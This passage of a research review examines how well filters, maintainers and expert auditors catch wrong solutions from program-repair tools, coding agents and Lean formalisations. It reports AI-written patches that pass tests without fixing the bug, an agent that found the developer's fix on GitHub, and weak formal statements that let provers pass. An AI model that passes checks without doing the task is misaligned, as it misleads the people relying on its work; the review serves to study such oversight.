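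Williams and colleagues then counted how many patches a developer would read before reaching a correct one. For random picking, they used the number that gives 85% or 95% confidence of reaching a correct patch. For a filter, they counted every wrong patch it accepted, plus one for the correct patch. In the ten-patch case, a filter that accepts the correct patches and three wrong ones would have a count of four. They included only the 45 classical bugs for which some tool had found a correct patch.

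Random picking took a median of three readings at either confidence level. Four of the filters also took a median of three, and Tian's classifier took four. The means varied more because a few bugs had dozens of patches. Random picking averaged 7.4 readings at 85% confidence and 9.0 at 95%. The naturalness filter averaged 8.5 and Invalidator 8.6, while the other three filters averaged between 10.4 and 11.3. For RepairLLaMA's patches, the median was 2 for random picking and between 2 and 2.5 for the filters.

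Random picking at 95% confidence matched or beat each filter on 71% to 96% of the 45 bugs, depending on the filter. The first column of figures below shows these percentages. The last three columns compare each filter's score with that of random picking at 95% confidence, using only the 29 bugs that had both correct and wrong patches.

| Filter | Random picking matched or beat it (of 45 bugs) | Filter needed fewer readings (of 29) | Same | More, or lost every correct patch |
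|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 32 | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | 34 | 11 | 3 | 15 |
| Invalidator | 37 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Tian's classifier | 38 | 7 | 1 | 21 |
| FIXCHECK | 43 | 2 | 8 | 19 |

The remaining 16 bugs had only correct patches. On these, a filter could at best tie with random picking, and ties count in favour of random picking. Some filters still did worse than random picking, and on 13 of the 16 bugs at least one filter rejected every patch. But on the 29 bugs where filtering could have helped, the naturalness filter did better than random picking more often than it did worse, which the figure of 71% obscures.

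### What the reading count leaves out

The scoring rule penalizes filters more than random picking because it assumes that the developer reads every wrong patch the filter accepted before reaching a correct one. In the ten-patch case, a filter that rejected nothing would score 9, worse than the 8 for random picking, although both developers have the same ten patches to read. Invalidator accepted all 21 wrong patches for a bug that also had 8 correct ones, so it scored 22, while random picking scored 8. If it also accepted all the correct patches, its user was no worse off than someone without a filter.

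A fairer comparison would apply the random-picking formula to the patches left after filtering. In the ten-patch case, once the filter has removed five wrong patches, reading three of the rest gives a 90% chance of finding a correct one, and reading four guarantees it. Without the filter, a reviewer has to read six patches for 85% confidence and eight for 95%.

Filters can help most when a bug has many patches. One bug had 35, only one of them correct. Random picking needed 34 readings for a 95% chance of finding it, while the naturalness filter needed three and Invalidator needed one. Both filters beat random picking on four of the eight bugs with more than 20 patches, but that is a very small sample, and there were bad failures too. On a bug with 100 patches, three of them correct, the naturalness filter needed 96 readings and random picking needed 63. Most bugs have few enough patches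 not to need a filter. For 31 of the 45 bugs, reading five patches at random gives at least a 95% chance of finding a correct one.

This comparison applies only when there is a correct patch to find, and 47 of the 92 classical bugs had none. Subtracting the patches for the other 45 bugs leaves about 140 to 160 wrong patches for these 47, or roughly three per bug. A filter that rejected them all would save its user from reading them and possibly accepting one, but the count doesn't include that benefit. With RepairLLaMA, only 8 of 50 bugs had no correct patch.

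Developers don't know in advance which bugs have a correct patch, or how many. The formula requires K, so they can't work out when they have reached 95% confidence. In practice, they read patches until one looks right or the list runs out.

The count also assumes that a developer recognises a correct patch on sight. Suppose instead that they mistake one wrong patch in ten for a correct one, always recognise a correct one, and stop at the first patch that looks right. With ten patches, two of them correct, they have about a 23% chance of stopping at a wrong one. If a filter first removes five wrong patches, the chance falls to about 10%. The wrong patches that get past a filter may be harder to recognise, which would reduce the benefit. Still, a filter could prevent mistakes even when it saves no reading, and Williams and colleagues' measure would not show this.

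Petke and colleagues' argument about reading time therefore holds up for typical bugs, but it is much less informative about how often developers will accept a wrong patch, especially when every patch on the list is wrong.

### What happens when the patches change

A filter's error rates depend on where the patches come from. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Attention*, 2022), a different group from the one behind Opad, tested existing filters on patches from PraPR. Most repair tools stop soon after their first plausible patch, but PraPR is fast enough to try every edit it can make. It produced 1,988 plausible patches, of which only 83 were correct.

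In an older collection, correct patches resembled the buggy code more closely than wrong ones did. Among PraPR's patches, the wrong ones scored slightly higher on two of the three similarity measures, a difference small enough to be chance. The developers' fixes were less similar to the buggy code than PraPR's wrong patches were on all three measures. Similarity to the buggy code is therefore a poor sign that a patch is correct.

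Similarity also depends on the text of the code, so two patches that behave the same can get different scores. In one example, PraPR replaced a condition with "false", so the block of code after it never ran. Deleting the block has the same effect, but one measure of distance from the original code gave 6 for PraPR's patch and 51 for the deletion.

On the older patches, ranking by similarity put the first correct patch between second and third place on average. On PraPR's patches, it did worse than random order. The first correct patch's average place was between 6.3 and 7.2, in lists that averaged 9.6 patches, while the (N + 1)/(K + 1) formula gives an expected place of 5.3 or better for random order.

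Learned filters also did worse on the new patches. Dynamic filters' performance fell less overall, though not on more complicated changes. PATCH-SIM rejected none of 29 correct patches in its first evaluation, but Wu and colleagues report that it rejected three of the ten correct patches it could process in Yang's study.

In Williams and colleagues' study, the naturalness filter kept 79% of the correct patches from RepairLLaMA, a language model, but caught only 23% of the wrong ones. On the classical set, it kept 54% of the correct patches and caught 49% of the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that language models write natural-looking code whether or not it is correct. A filter that judges code by how closely it resembles ordinary code is likely to struggle with solvers trained to produce such code.

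### Correct fixes that filters throw away

Song and Oh studied how filtering affects the output of ten repair tools. They took each tool's patches in the order it had generated them, applied a filter, and counted the bugs that still had a correct patch. A bug fixed by several tools counts once for each of them. Shibboleth, one of the filters, only reorders patches, while the others remove them.

| Filter | Correct patch comes first | Correct patch anywhere in the list | Patches read to reach the first correct ones |
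|---|---|---|---|
| None | 176 | 213 | 609 |
| PATCH-SIM | 127 | 156 | 490 |
| ODS | 58 | 69 | 100 |
| Shibboleth | 152 | 213 | 555 |
| Hand-written rules | 174 | 200 | 286 |
| PRISM | 185 | 213 | 537 |

PATCH-SIM lost 57 of the 213 fixes, so although it appears to save 119 readings, the number of patches read per remaining fix rose from 2.9 to 3.1. ODS cut the total from 609 readings to 100, but it lost two thirds of the fixes.

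PRISM, Song and Oh's own filter, was the only one that both reduced how much reviewers had to read and put more correct patches first. It runs a static analyser on the program before and after the patch and records what changed, such as whether the patch removes a possible crash or makes a function always return the same value. A learning algorithm combines 66 such features into a logical formula. It looks for the formula that rejects the most wrong patches while keeping at least 90% of the correct patches in the training data.

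PRISM saved a modest 72 readings across 213 fixes, or about one reading for every three fixes. Song and Oh chose the 90% threshold because, in their experiments, it removed the most wrong patches without reducing the number of fixes, so the fact that PRISM lost no fixes is partly a result of tuning. Stricter filtering catches more wrong patches but quickly loses more correct ones. On a separate set of 1,829 labelled patches, PRISM caught 34% of the wrong ones when it kept 90% of the correct ones, and 51% when it kept 70%.

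The hand-written rules, which Song and Oh based on patterns in PRISM's formula, saved 323 readings but lost 13 fixes, or about 25 readings saved for each fix lost. A team with many bugs and few reviewers might accept that trade-off. All but 26 of the saved readings came from the two repair tools with the longest lists, which again suggests that filters are mainly useful for long lists.

Song and Oh compared PRISM with each tool's generation order, not with random order, and Williams and colleagues did not include PRISM in their study. How PRISM would compare with random picking is unknown.

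A filter can also use information from the developer that the code lacks. *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (2020) describes a tool that removes patches according to the developer's answers to questions about the bug. Developers who used it repaired 62.5% more bugs and spent 25.3% less time debugging. Even when every patch was wrong, their performance did not fall significantly, and some wrong patches helped by pointing to the faulty line. This filtering takes the developer's attention as well as machine time, but that attention goes to understanding the bug, which the developer would have to do anyway.

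### Newer filters

Learned filters have the best recent accuracy figures. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *ComPass*, trained the language model BERT on pairs of programs that are written differently but do the same thing. For example, one program might use a "while" loop where the other uses a "for" loop. This should teach the model to ignore superficial differences. They then trained it to classify patches, and it classified 88.4% of 2,274 patches from Defects4J correctly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness*, trained more than 500 filters that represent code in different ways, and the most accurate reached 83.7%.

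These results come from an unusually favourable mix of patches. *CL4SE* (2026), which builds a language-model benchmark on the 2,274 patches, counts 1,105 as correct, or nearly half. ComPass's published figures imply that it accepts about 89% of correct patches and 12% of wrong ones. At those rates, its precision would fall from 87.5% to about 58% on a set like Williams and colleagues' classical one, where only 16% of patches are correct. That would still be higher than the precision of any filter they tested, but Yang and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that the rates would hold on a new set. Zhang, Shang and colleagues compared ComPass with seven other filters but not with random picking.

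*The Best of Both Worlds* (2022), which combines learned and hand-designed features, took its initial correct examples from fixes that human developers had committed. If people wrote most of the correct training examples and machines generated most of the wrong ones, a classifier can score well by learning to tell who wrote a patch, without learning whether the patch is correct.

Filters built on more capable language models are meant to compare a patch with what the requester asked for. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) introduces RETRACE, which uses a language model to reconstruct the issue that a patch appears to solve. It then compares this reconstruction with the original issue and uses any mismatch to guide a revision. *PatchGuru* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to turn written descriptions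 into checks that a computer can run. Both tools address a weakness of the older filters, most of which don't use the request at all.

It is hard to say how much better these filters are than picking at random, because there seems to be no published comparison that uses a filter built on a leading 2026 model. LLM4PatchCorrect, the only filter in Williams and colleagues' study that relies on prompting a language model, uses StarCoder-7B, which is weak by current standards. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) tested language models on 100 correct and 100 incorrect patches from an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, and a single model call gave the right verdict 80% to 87% of the time. But the models could see the developers' fix, so the figure doesn't apply to a filter that has to work without one.

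Random picking is also less useful as a baseline for coding agents, which often submit a single patch. With N = 1 there is nothing to rank, and the developer needs to know whether to trust that patch. The relevant measures are then the filter's precision and how many good patches it rejects.

Agents and repair tools that generate many candidate patches have to choose one, and Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, tested a learned selector for making that choice. The data included 55,466 candidate patches from RepairLLaMA's archive for 488 Defects4J bugs. Many of the patches had no reliable label, so Nafis calculated the range of results over every possible way of filling in the missing labels. Across that range, the selector's success rate was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points higher than that of taking the first patch generated. With further evidence on the labels, the selector beat simpler methods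 in all 16 comparisons on Defects4J.

On two other benchmarks, the selector did worse than choosing the patch that the models generated most often, which requires no training.

Nafis also found that more tests cannot always settle which of two selectors is better, because a test can show that a patch is wrong but never that it is right. If two selectors would tie with every unlabelled patch counted as wrong, no number of further tests can separate them. For one such comparison, Nafis ran tests for 34.7 hours of computing time without settling it. Re-running the developers' own fix settled it in 0.8 hours by showing that some of the archived failures were errors in the test setup. Such errors were common for some models. On bugs where both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had reproduced the developers' fix exactly, the archive listed 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures, but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's.

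## What developers accept and reject

A person still has to read the patches that remain after any filtering. On most shared software projects, a patch arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that needs approval before it joins the main code. A maintainer, someone with authority over the project, accepts it or requests changes. Maintainers judge whether the code does what it should and whether it is readable, documented and in the project's style. Only the first judgement concerns unintended solutions, but a single acceptance figure combines it with the others.

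### Passing the tests and passing review

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the decisions of people who maintain the software. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which builds documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, meaning accepted into the main code.

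METR put each patch into a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue, and did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a machine had written it. The maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks on these old versions, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had instructed the agents to write proper ones, but otherwise to review as they normally would.

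METR counted a patch as a success only if it passed the tests and a maintainer accepted it. By this measure, the models' average success rate was 34.9 percentage points lower than their average score on the tests alone. But the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%. This adjustment reduced the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concluded that, even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

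The adjustment rests on 47 patches. From sampling error alone, the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error estimates leave out this uncertainty. Using the ends of that range instead of 68% would give a gap of roughly 17 or 30 points, so there would still be a gap, but the 24-point estimate is less precise than it looks. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers are needlessly strict with AI patches as often as with human ones. That may be wrong, because a maintainer might remember a human patch from when the project merged it, or recognise patterns typical of a language model.

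Taken at face value, the 68% means that expert reviewers turned away nearly a third of the solutions their own projects had found good enough, but requesting changes is milder than rejecting a patch outright. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable. A human author would normally make the requested changes and try again, whereas the AI agents had one attempt. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8. About a third of the original gap therefore came from patches the maintainers thought were nearly ready.

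The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could be due to either a strict reviewer or a demanding project. The models are also old by now, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found only weak evidence that the gap was widening as models improved.

### Faults of function and faults of style

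The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had bugs or did not resolve the issue, and some broke other code in the project. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR's 24-point gap includes all of these rejections, so it overstates how many unintended solutions the maintainers found.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without doing the job. With Claude 4 Opus, acceptance hardly rose, but many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. For someone worried about unintended solutions, clumsy code is a much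 smaller problem than code that does the wrong thing, because a reader can see that code is clumsy.

An earlier and much smaller study by METR (2025) counted these faults separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and METR staff read 15 of the resulting patches. None was fit to merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, which the agent had not seen, and one of those four still got the core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. Four patches are far too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that reviewers who reject test-passing patches often have reasons unrelated to what the code does.

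METR estimated that the four patches needed an average of 26 minutes' work each before a project could merge them. The original developers took 1.3 hours per issue to write their own solutions. The estimates are rough, and the two projects have higher standards for documentation and testing than most.

METR excluded several other runs after checking them and noticing that the agent had found the human developer's solution on GitHub. Tests and maintainers reading the code can't be expected to catch such a patch, since the code itself is fine and only the record of how the agent worked shows where the patch came from.

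### How far reviewers agree

If maintainers reject a third of the patches that their own projects merged, two reviewers must often disagree about the same patch. Le, Bao and colleagues measured such disagreement directly in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018). They took 189 patches from eight repair tools and divided 35 professional developers into groups of five, so that every patch received five judgements. Each developer saw the tool's patch, the original developers' fix and the failing test, and judged whether the two patches were equivalent.

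All five developers agreed on 118 of the 189 patches (62%), calling 95 wrong and 23 correct. Excluding "I don't know" answers, they were unanimous on 155. Only two patches had no majority. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, averaged 0.69 across pairs of developers. Researchers usually describe that as substantial agreement.

The conditions were favourable because the developers could compare each patch with the right answer. Still, at least one of the five disagreed with the majority or could not decide on 71 patches. Le and colleagues asked 11 developers who had gone against the majority to look at the patch again, without saying why. Eight replied, and five of them changed their answer to match the majority. The sample is small, but the result suggests that much of the disagreement came from slips that a second look can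 correct with little effort.

Researchers who build repair tools had already labelled the same patches and called 45 correct. A majority of the developers rejected ten of those. Le and colleagues also ran two test generators, DiffTGen and Randoop, against the original fixes. Together the tests exposed 51 of the 152 patches that the majority called wrong, and none that the majority called correct. The developers therefore caught everything the tests caught and about a hundred more patches. But the majority vote was the standard of correctness, so the comparison would miss any mistake shared by most of the five developers.

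In *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019), participants agreed unanimously on 153 of 174 patches, a much higher share. Tool authors had already labelled all of these patches as correct. Wu and colleagues report that only 45 of the 177 patches in the final collection differed in their text from the developers' fix, so most were easy to recognise as equivalent to it.

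### People who receive a wrong patch

Someone reviewing a new patch has no correct fix to compare it with, and reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Several experiments have tested accuracy more directly by giving people patches that pass every test but that the researchers know are wrong.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Program Repair*, asked 20 graduate students to fix eight Defects4J bugs. Twelve of the students also received the output of a repair tool, and when it included a patch, they had to say whether the patch was correct. The researchers had warned them that it might not be. The students recognised 21 of 23 correct patches but only 5 of 21 wrong ones, even though they spent longer on the wrong ones, an average of 10.3 minutes against 7.3 for correct ones.

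These students accepted 91% of the correct patches (their recall) and 76% of the wrong ones (their false acceptance rate). Among the classical patches that Williams and colleagues collected, 16% were correct. If reviewers with the students' error rates screened those patches, only about 19% of the ones they accepted would be correct. In the earlier example of ten patches, two of them correct, these error rates would raise the chance of stopping at a wrong patch from 23% to about 77%.

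With only 21 judgements from a dozen students, the actual false acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 90%. A larger experiment supports the same finding. In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024) gave 40 students four bugs each, with about 30 minutes per bug. Each student worked on one bug without a suggested patch. For the other three, they received the original developers' fix, a correct patch from a repair tool, or a wrong patch from a repair tool that passed every test. The researchers told them that passing all the tests did not necessarily mean the bug was fixed.

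Of the 40 students who received a wrong patch, 27 submitted an incorrect solution that passed the tests, compared with 6 of the 40 who worked without a suggestion. Eight students who received a wrong patch submitted a correct solution, compared with 15 who worked without a suggestion.

Many of the students doubted the wrong patches, which they rated 6.05 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.75 for the correct patches from repair tools. One wrote that a patch seemed to be "treating symptoms rather than disease". These doubts rarely led to a better solution, perhaps because so few of the students understood the bug. In their written explanations, 30 of the 40 students with a wrong patch failed to show that they understood the bug, compared with 27 of the 89 with a correct one. About three quarters of the students who didn't understand the bug submitted the suggested patch, whether it was right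 or wrong.

*Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (Tao, Kim and colleagues, 2014), the oldest of these experiments, had 95 participants, including 28 professional engineers. They worked on five bugs and received either the name of the faulty method or one of two machine-generated patches. Both patches passed the tests, but developers and students in an earlier survey had ranked one as more acceptable. This ranking mixes correctness with readability, so the "poor" patches are not necessarily wrong. Correctness was hard to judge even for the three graders, who initially disagreed on 54 of the 337 submissions despite having a written description of the correct behaviour for each bug.

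The table gives the share of submitted solutions that were correct, followed by the average time per bug.

| Experiment | No patch supplied | Poor or wrong patch | Good patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 48%, 17.3 min | 33%, 16.3 min | 71%, 14.7 min |
| Zhang and colleagues | 70%, 21.8 min | 23%, 17.0 min | 88%, 19.8 min |
| Eladawy and colleagues | 60%, 24.9 min | 22%, 23.5 min | 94%, 18.1 min |

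In all three experiments, people did worse with a bad patch than with no patch. They also did not take longer, so a team could not spot the problem from the hours its developers spend.

Giving people several patches to choose from does not seem to help. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) told two groups of developers which line was faulty and gave one group five patches for that line. All five passed the tests, but only one was correct. The group with patches produced no more correct solutions than the other and was no faster. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, students recognised every correct patch from the two tools that offered a single patch, but only 60% of those from PraPR, which offered five on average. PraPR's patches were also in compiled form, which made them harder to read.

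Users of the interactive filter described earlier handled wrong patches better, perhaps because they had to answer questions about the bug before choosing a patch.

Most of the participants were students working under a time limit on software they had never seen. Eladawy and colleagues found no sign that programming experience helped people resist a wrong patch, but half of those who gave their age were 24 or younger, and none of the participants had developed the software they were fixing. A maintainer who has worked on a project for years may notice faults that they could not.

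### What a rejection rate leaves out

METR found that maintainers turn down half of the patches that pass the tests, so review appears to catch problems that the tests miss. This rejection rate shows that reviewers are not simply approving everything, but it doesn't measure the quality of the patches they accept, which are the ones that reach users.

The share of patches that developers accept does not show how accurately they judge them. Eladawy and colleagues report that developers at Facebook judged 48% of the patches from its repair tool, SapFix, to be correct and edited half of those by hand. If 48 of every 100 patches were good and the developers judged all 100 correctly, they would accept 48. They would also accept 48 if 60 were good and they accepted 36 of those along with 12 of the 40 bad ones, but then a quarter of the accepted patches would be wrong.

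Acceptance can also change for reasons unrelated to correctness. Bloomberg built a tool called B-Assist that suggests patches inside pull requests its engineers are already working on, and this led to higher acceptance rates, according to *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg* (2023). Better timing makes a suggestion more convenient, and probably easier to judge because the engineer has the code in mind, but it does not make the patch more correct. A company that measures its repair tool by acceptance rate could therefore see the rate rise when the patches are no better.

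METR's study contains a better sign that experts catch wrong patches. The maintainers reviewed 265 patches that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed them, the latter for 27 issues. They approved a failed patch for only one of the 27 issues. They accepted between a third and a half of the patches that had passed, and at that rate they would have approved at least ten of the 31. So maintainers who know a project can tell many broken patches from working ones by reading them. METR ran this check to find out whether the tests were rejecting good work, and it did not choose the 31 patches at random.

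However, a wrong patch is probably easier to recognise if it fails a test than if it passes them all, and reviewers normally see the ones that pass. One way to measure what maintainers miss is to give them patches for their own project that pass the tests but are known to be wrong, as Eladawy and colleagues did with students. Another is to count how many accepted patches a project later has to withdraw. METR could not count withdrawals in its study because the maintainers' approvals were hypothetical and nobody used the code afterwards.

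### Minutes per patch

METR asked its maintainers how long each review took but did not report the times. The older experiments give some idea of how long review takes. Zhang and colleagues' students judged 44 patches at an average of 8.9 minutes each, or about six and a half hours in total. They caught five wrong patches, one for every 78 minutes of review, and misjudged two correct ones.

People judge patches much faster when they can see a correct solution. In the study by Le and colleagues, each developer judged 27 patches in no more than an hour, or just over two minutes per patch. Five judgements of each patch therefore took at most 11 minutes of developers' time, which works out to at most 14 minutes for each patch that the majority called wrong. The two experiments used different patches and different people, so the ratio of 78 to 14 is only a rough guide to how much time a reference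 solution saves.

All these figures are for small changes, often to a single line. The human patches in METR's main study changed about 17 lines on average, and those in its 2025 study changed more than 500, which is too many to review properly in nine minutes.

Most of the 103 respondents to the survey in *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* were willing to review machine-made patches. Most set their limit at five patches, though 22% would read up to ten. But 63% would not wait more than an hour for a tool to produce them, and 82% said they usually fix a bug themselves within two hours. At nine minutes each, five patches take 45 minutes to read and ten take an hour and a half. If the tool has also used its full hour, a developer who reads ten patches and finds none of them right has spent two and a half hours, longer than most respondents usually need to fix a bug by hand.

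## Expert audits of formal statements

Unlike a code reviewer, who has to judge the code itself, a reviewer of a formal proof can skip most of it because the proof kernel checks every step. The reviewer needs to read only the formal statement and the definitions behind it. Unless the checker is faulty, any unintended solution must be a valid proof of the wrong statement. Auditors look for wrong statements by comparing each formal statement with the text it should express, which requires knowing both the mathematics and the proof language.

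### What an auditor compares

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *M2F*, give an unusually explicit checklist. (They are a different group from the one behind PatchDiff.) M2F is an AI system that turns textbooks into Lean, and a human expert compared its theorem statements with the matching passages on four points:

- the quantifiers and their order, including any "for all" that the prose only implies
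- restrictions on the objects, for example that a set is not empty or a function is bounded
- the strength of the conclusion
- assumptions that the Lean version has added or dropped

Quantifier order is easy to get wrong, and a mistake changes the meaning. For example, every whole number has a larger one, but swapping the quantifiers gives the false claim that some whole number is larger than all the others.

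The checklist leaves out definitions. A statement can match its source line by line and still use a term that the library defines differently. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) often encountered this problem in research papers, as they report in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. A "solution" to a differential equation can mean several things, and papers do not always make clear which one their authors intend. Browning and colleagues thank twelve authors for answering questions about their work.

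An auditor also has to decide where a fault came from. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a public library of Lean statements, mostly about research problems, and sorts misformalisations by origin. The translator may have misread a clear text, the text may have left something out, or the text may be wrong. Of the 291 cases that contributors had fixed, at least 83% arose in translation. Faults in the original text are the hardest for a Lean expert from outside the field to fix, because the expert has no correct text to compare the statement with.

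### Auditing a cube root

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, re-examined miniF2F, a widely used collection of 488 competition and textbook problems. In one problem, r is a real number with ∛r + 1/∛r = 3, and the task is to show that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. This is true, because cubing the first equation leads to r + 1/r = 18, and cubing that leads to r³ + 1/r³ = 5778.

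The Lean version takes any real number r, assumes that r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3, and concludes that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The quantifier, assumption and conclusion all match the original, so an auditor who stopped here would approve the statement.

The auditor still has to check the power function. In school mathematics, the cube root of −8 is −2. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, defines powers of negative numbers through the complex numbers, and its value for (−8)^(1/3) is 1. The Lean statement allows negative r, so the auditor should test a negative value.

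When r = −(3 + √5)³, or about −143.6, Mathlib's r^(1/3) is (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618. Its reciprocal is about 0.382, and the two add up to exactly 3. The assumption therefore holds, but r³ + 1/r³ is negative and can't be 5778, so the statement is false.

Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that a negative counterexample exists. They then offered three repairs: require r to be at least 0, define the root function as it is taught in school, or add an assumption that excludes the negative value. Repairs also need auditing, because an added condition can weaken a theorem. Requiring r ≥ 0 does not weaken this one, because under the school definition a negative r has a negative cube root, so the sum could never be 3. The corrected collection uses the school definition. An AI prover that had failed on the old statement then proved the new one.

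A false statement like this mostly wastes the solver's effort, since nobody can prove it. It does more harm when a task also accepts disproofs, because a solver could then "refute" a true theorem by exploiting a quirk of the library. A statement that is too weak is worse, because a proof exists and Lean accepts the proof.

Another miniF2F problem is to find the maximum of an expression, which is 112. The Lean version required only a proof that the expression never exceeds 112, which does not show that it can reach 112. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad requires a proof of an inequality and the cases in which the two sides are equal. The Lean version left out the equality cases, so a solver could pass by proving only the inequality.

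### Which differences count as errors

Ospanov and colleagues report errors in about 40% of miniF2F's formal statements. They also report discrepancies in more than half of the problems and corrections to more than 300 statements. Their results for separate groups of problems help explain the 40% figure.

| Group | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 16 | the cube root problem |
| Simplified | 88 | an equation with three added assumptions that certain expressions are not zero |
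| Excessively simplified | 81 | the distance between two points, stated with four coordinates instead of points in a plane |

These groups total 185 of the 488 statements (38%), so the headline figure appears to count simplifications as errors. Only 3% of the statements were unprovable.

Ospanov and colleagues wanted to know how well an AI system would do in a mathematics olympiad, where solving an easier problem earns little or no credit. The simplifications matter a great deal for that purpose, because the AI prover Goedel-V2 proved 73 of the 81 excessively simplified statements but only 55 of the corrected versions.

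For someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true, many simplifications are harmless. The three added assumptions in the table only make explicit that the original equation never divides by zero. Most mathematicians would probably also accept the four coordinates as a faithful description of two points. Other simplifications, such as omitting the equality question, lose part of the original problem. The published breakdown doesn't separate harmless simplifications from statements that are too weak, so the share of miniF2F statements that allow an unintended proof could be anywhere from a few per cent to about a third.

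Errors in the informal texts caused much of the trouble. In one experiment, an AI translator wrote Lean statements from miniF2F's informal texts, and Goedel-V2 tried to prove them. Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems, but the rate fell to 49.2% when oversimplified problems earned no credit. After Ospanov and colleagues corrected the texts, the same translator and prover scored 74.2% and 69.7%, narrowing the gap from 28 points to less than 5.

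Corrections can introduce new errors. One corrected statement, as printed in the paper, lists the options of a multiple-choice question as 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32, but the competition's options include 0, 1 and log₂ 5. The right answer, 2, is on both lists, so proving the statement would not reveal the error.

Another correction opens a loophole. The original Lean version of a 1997 olympiad problem supplied the list of number pairs that solve an equation, which made the task easier. The corrected version leaves the list blank for the solver to fill in, but a solver could write "all pairs that satisfy the equation" and finish the proof in one line. The library that Firsching and colleagues describe also uses blanks for problems that ask for an answer. For such problems, a person has to read the answer as well as the statement.

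### What specialists missed

AnnalsChallenge, a dataset that Browning and colleagues released in 2026, is a better test of expert auditing than competition problems, which are short and whose translators may have worked quickly. It contains the main theorems of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading pure mathematics journal. The team wrote the Lean statements by hand over ten months. Mathematicians with Lean experience then reviewed each one in depth, looking for wrong edge cases, missing assumptions and misreadings of the paper.

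After this review, the team ran three AI audits on every file, using Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then Claude Fable 5 again. They prompted the models to look for subtle errors in the statements and definitions, and suggested testing special cases. People checked the findings. For 32 of the 50 papers, the audits found nothing mathematically significant. For 11, they found mistakes in the team's own formalisation. For the other 7, the Lean statement followed the paper, but the paper had left out an assumption without which the theorem is false.

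So 22% of the statements still contained a mistake after specialists had written and reviewed them. With only 50 statements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 36%. These were also among the easier theorems to state. The team had rated 207 papers from 1 to 5 by how hard their main results would be to write in Lean. Of the 50 chosen, 36 had the easiest rating, which means Mathlib already contains every definition needed, and none had a rating of 4 or 5.

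Browning and colleagues do not report how many mistakes the manual review had already caught, so the figure is not the reviewers' miss rate. They also do not report how many of the AI findings were false alarms, or whether any of the 11 mistakes would have allowed an easy proof.

The omissions in the papers were nearly all trivial. One theorem fails when a set is empty, another when n = 2, and another possibly when a quantity T equals 1. Readers of the journal supply such conditions without noticing, and the proofs in the papers are not in doubt. Human reviewers had found slips in two other papers, including a definition with "least" where the author meant "greatest". A machine that accepts disproofs would accept a disproof of any of these false statements, however trivial the omission.

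No further misformalisations have been found since the release, and solvers had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements by 2 October 2026. A proof shows that a statement is true, but not that it is strong enough.

By contrast, Wang and colleagues report that all 875 target statements in M2F's proof stage passed an expert audit, and that the textbook statements needed no edits. M2F produced 153,853 lines of Lean from 479 pages on real and convex analysis, including part of a research paper. If the expert missed nothing, the statements' error rate is very unlikely to exceed about 0.4%.

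Some of the difference from AnnalsChallenge is probably real, because textbooks usually state their assumptions in full and analysis at this level is well represented in Mathlib. But an auditor who overlooked mistakes would also report the M2F result. The AnnalsChallenge team believed its 50 statements were ready for a final check, and the 11 mistakes were found only when something else examined them. Wang and colleagues describe no second audit and kept no record for each statement. Their checklist covers assumptions and conclusions but does not mention definitions, and one wrong definition can spoil every theorem that uses it.

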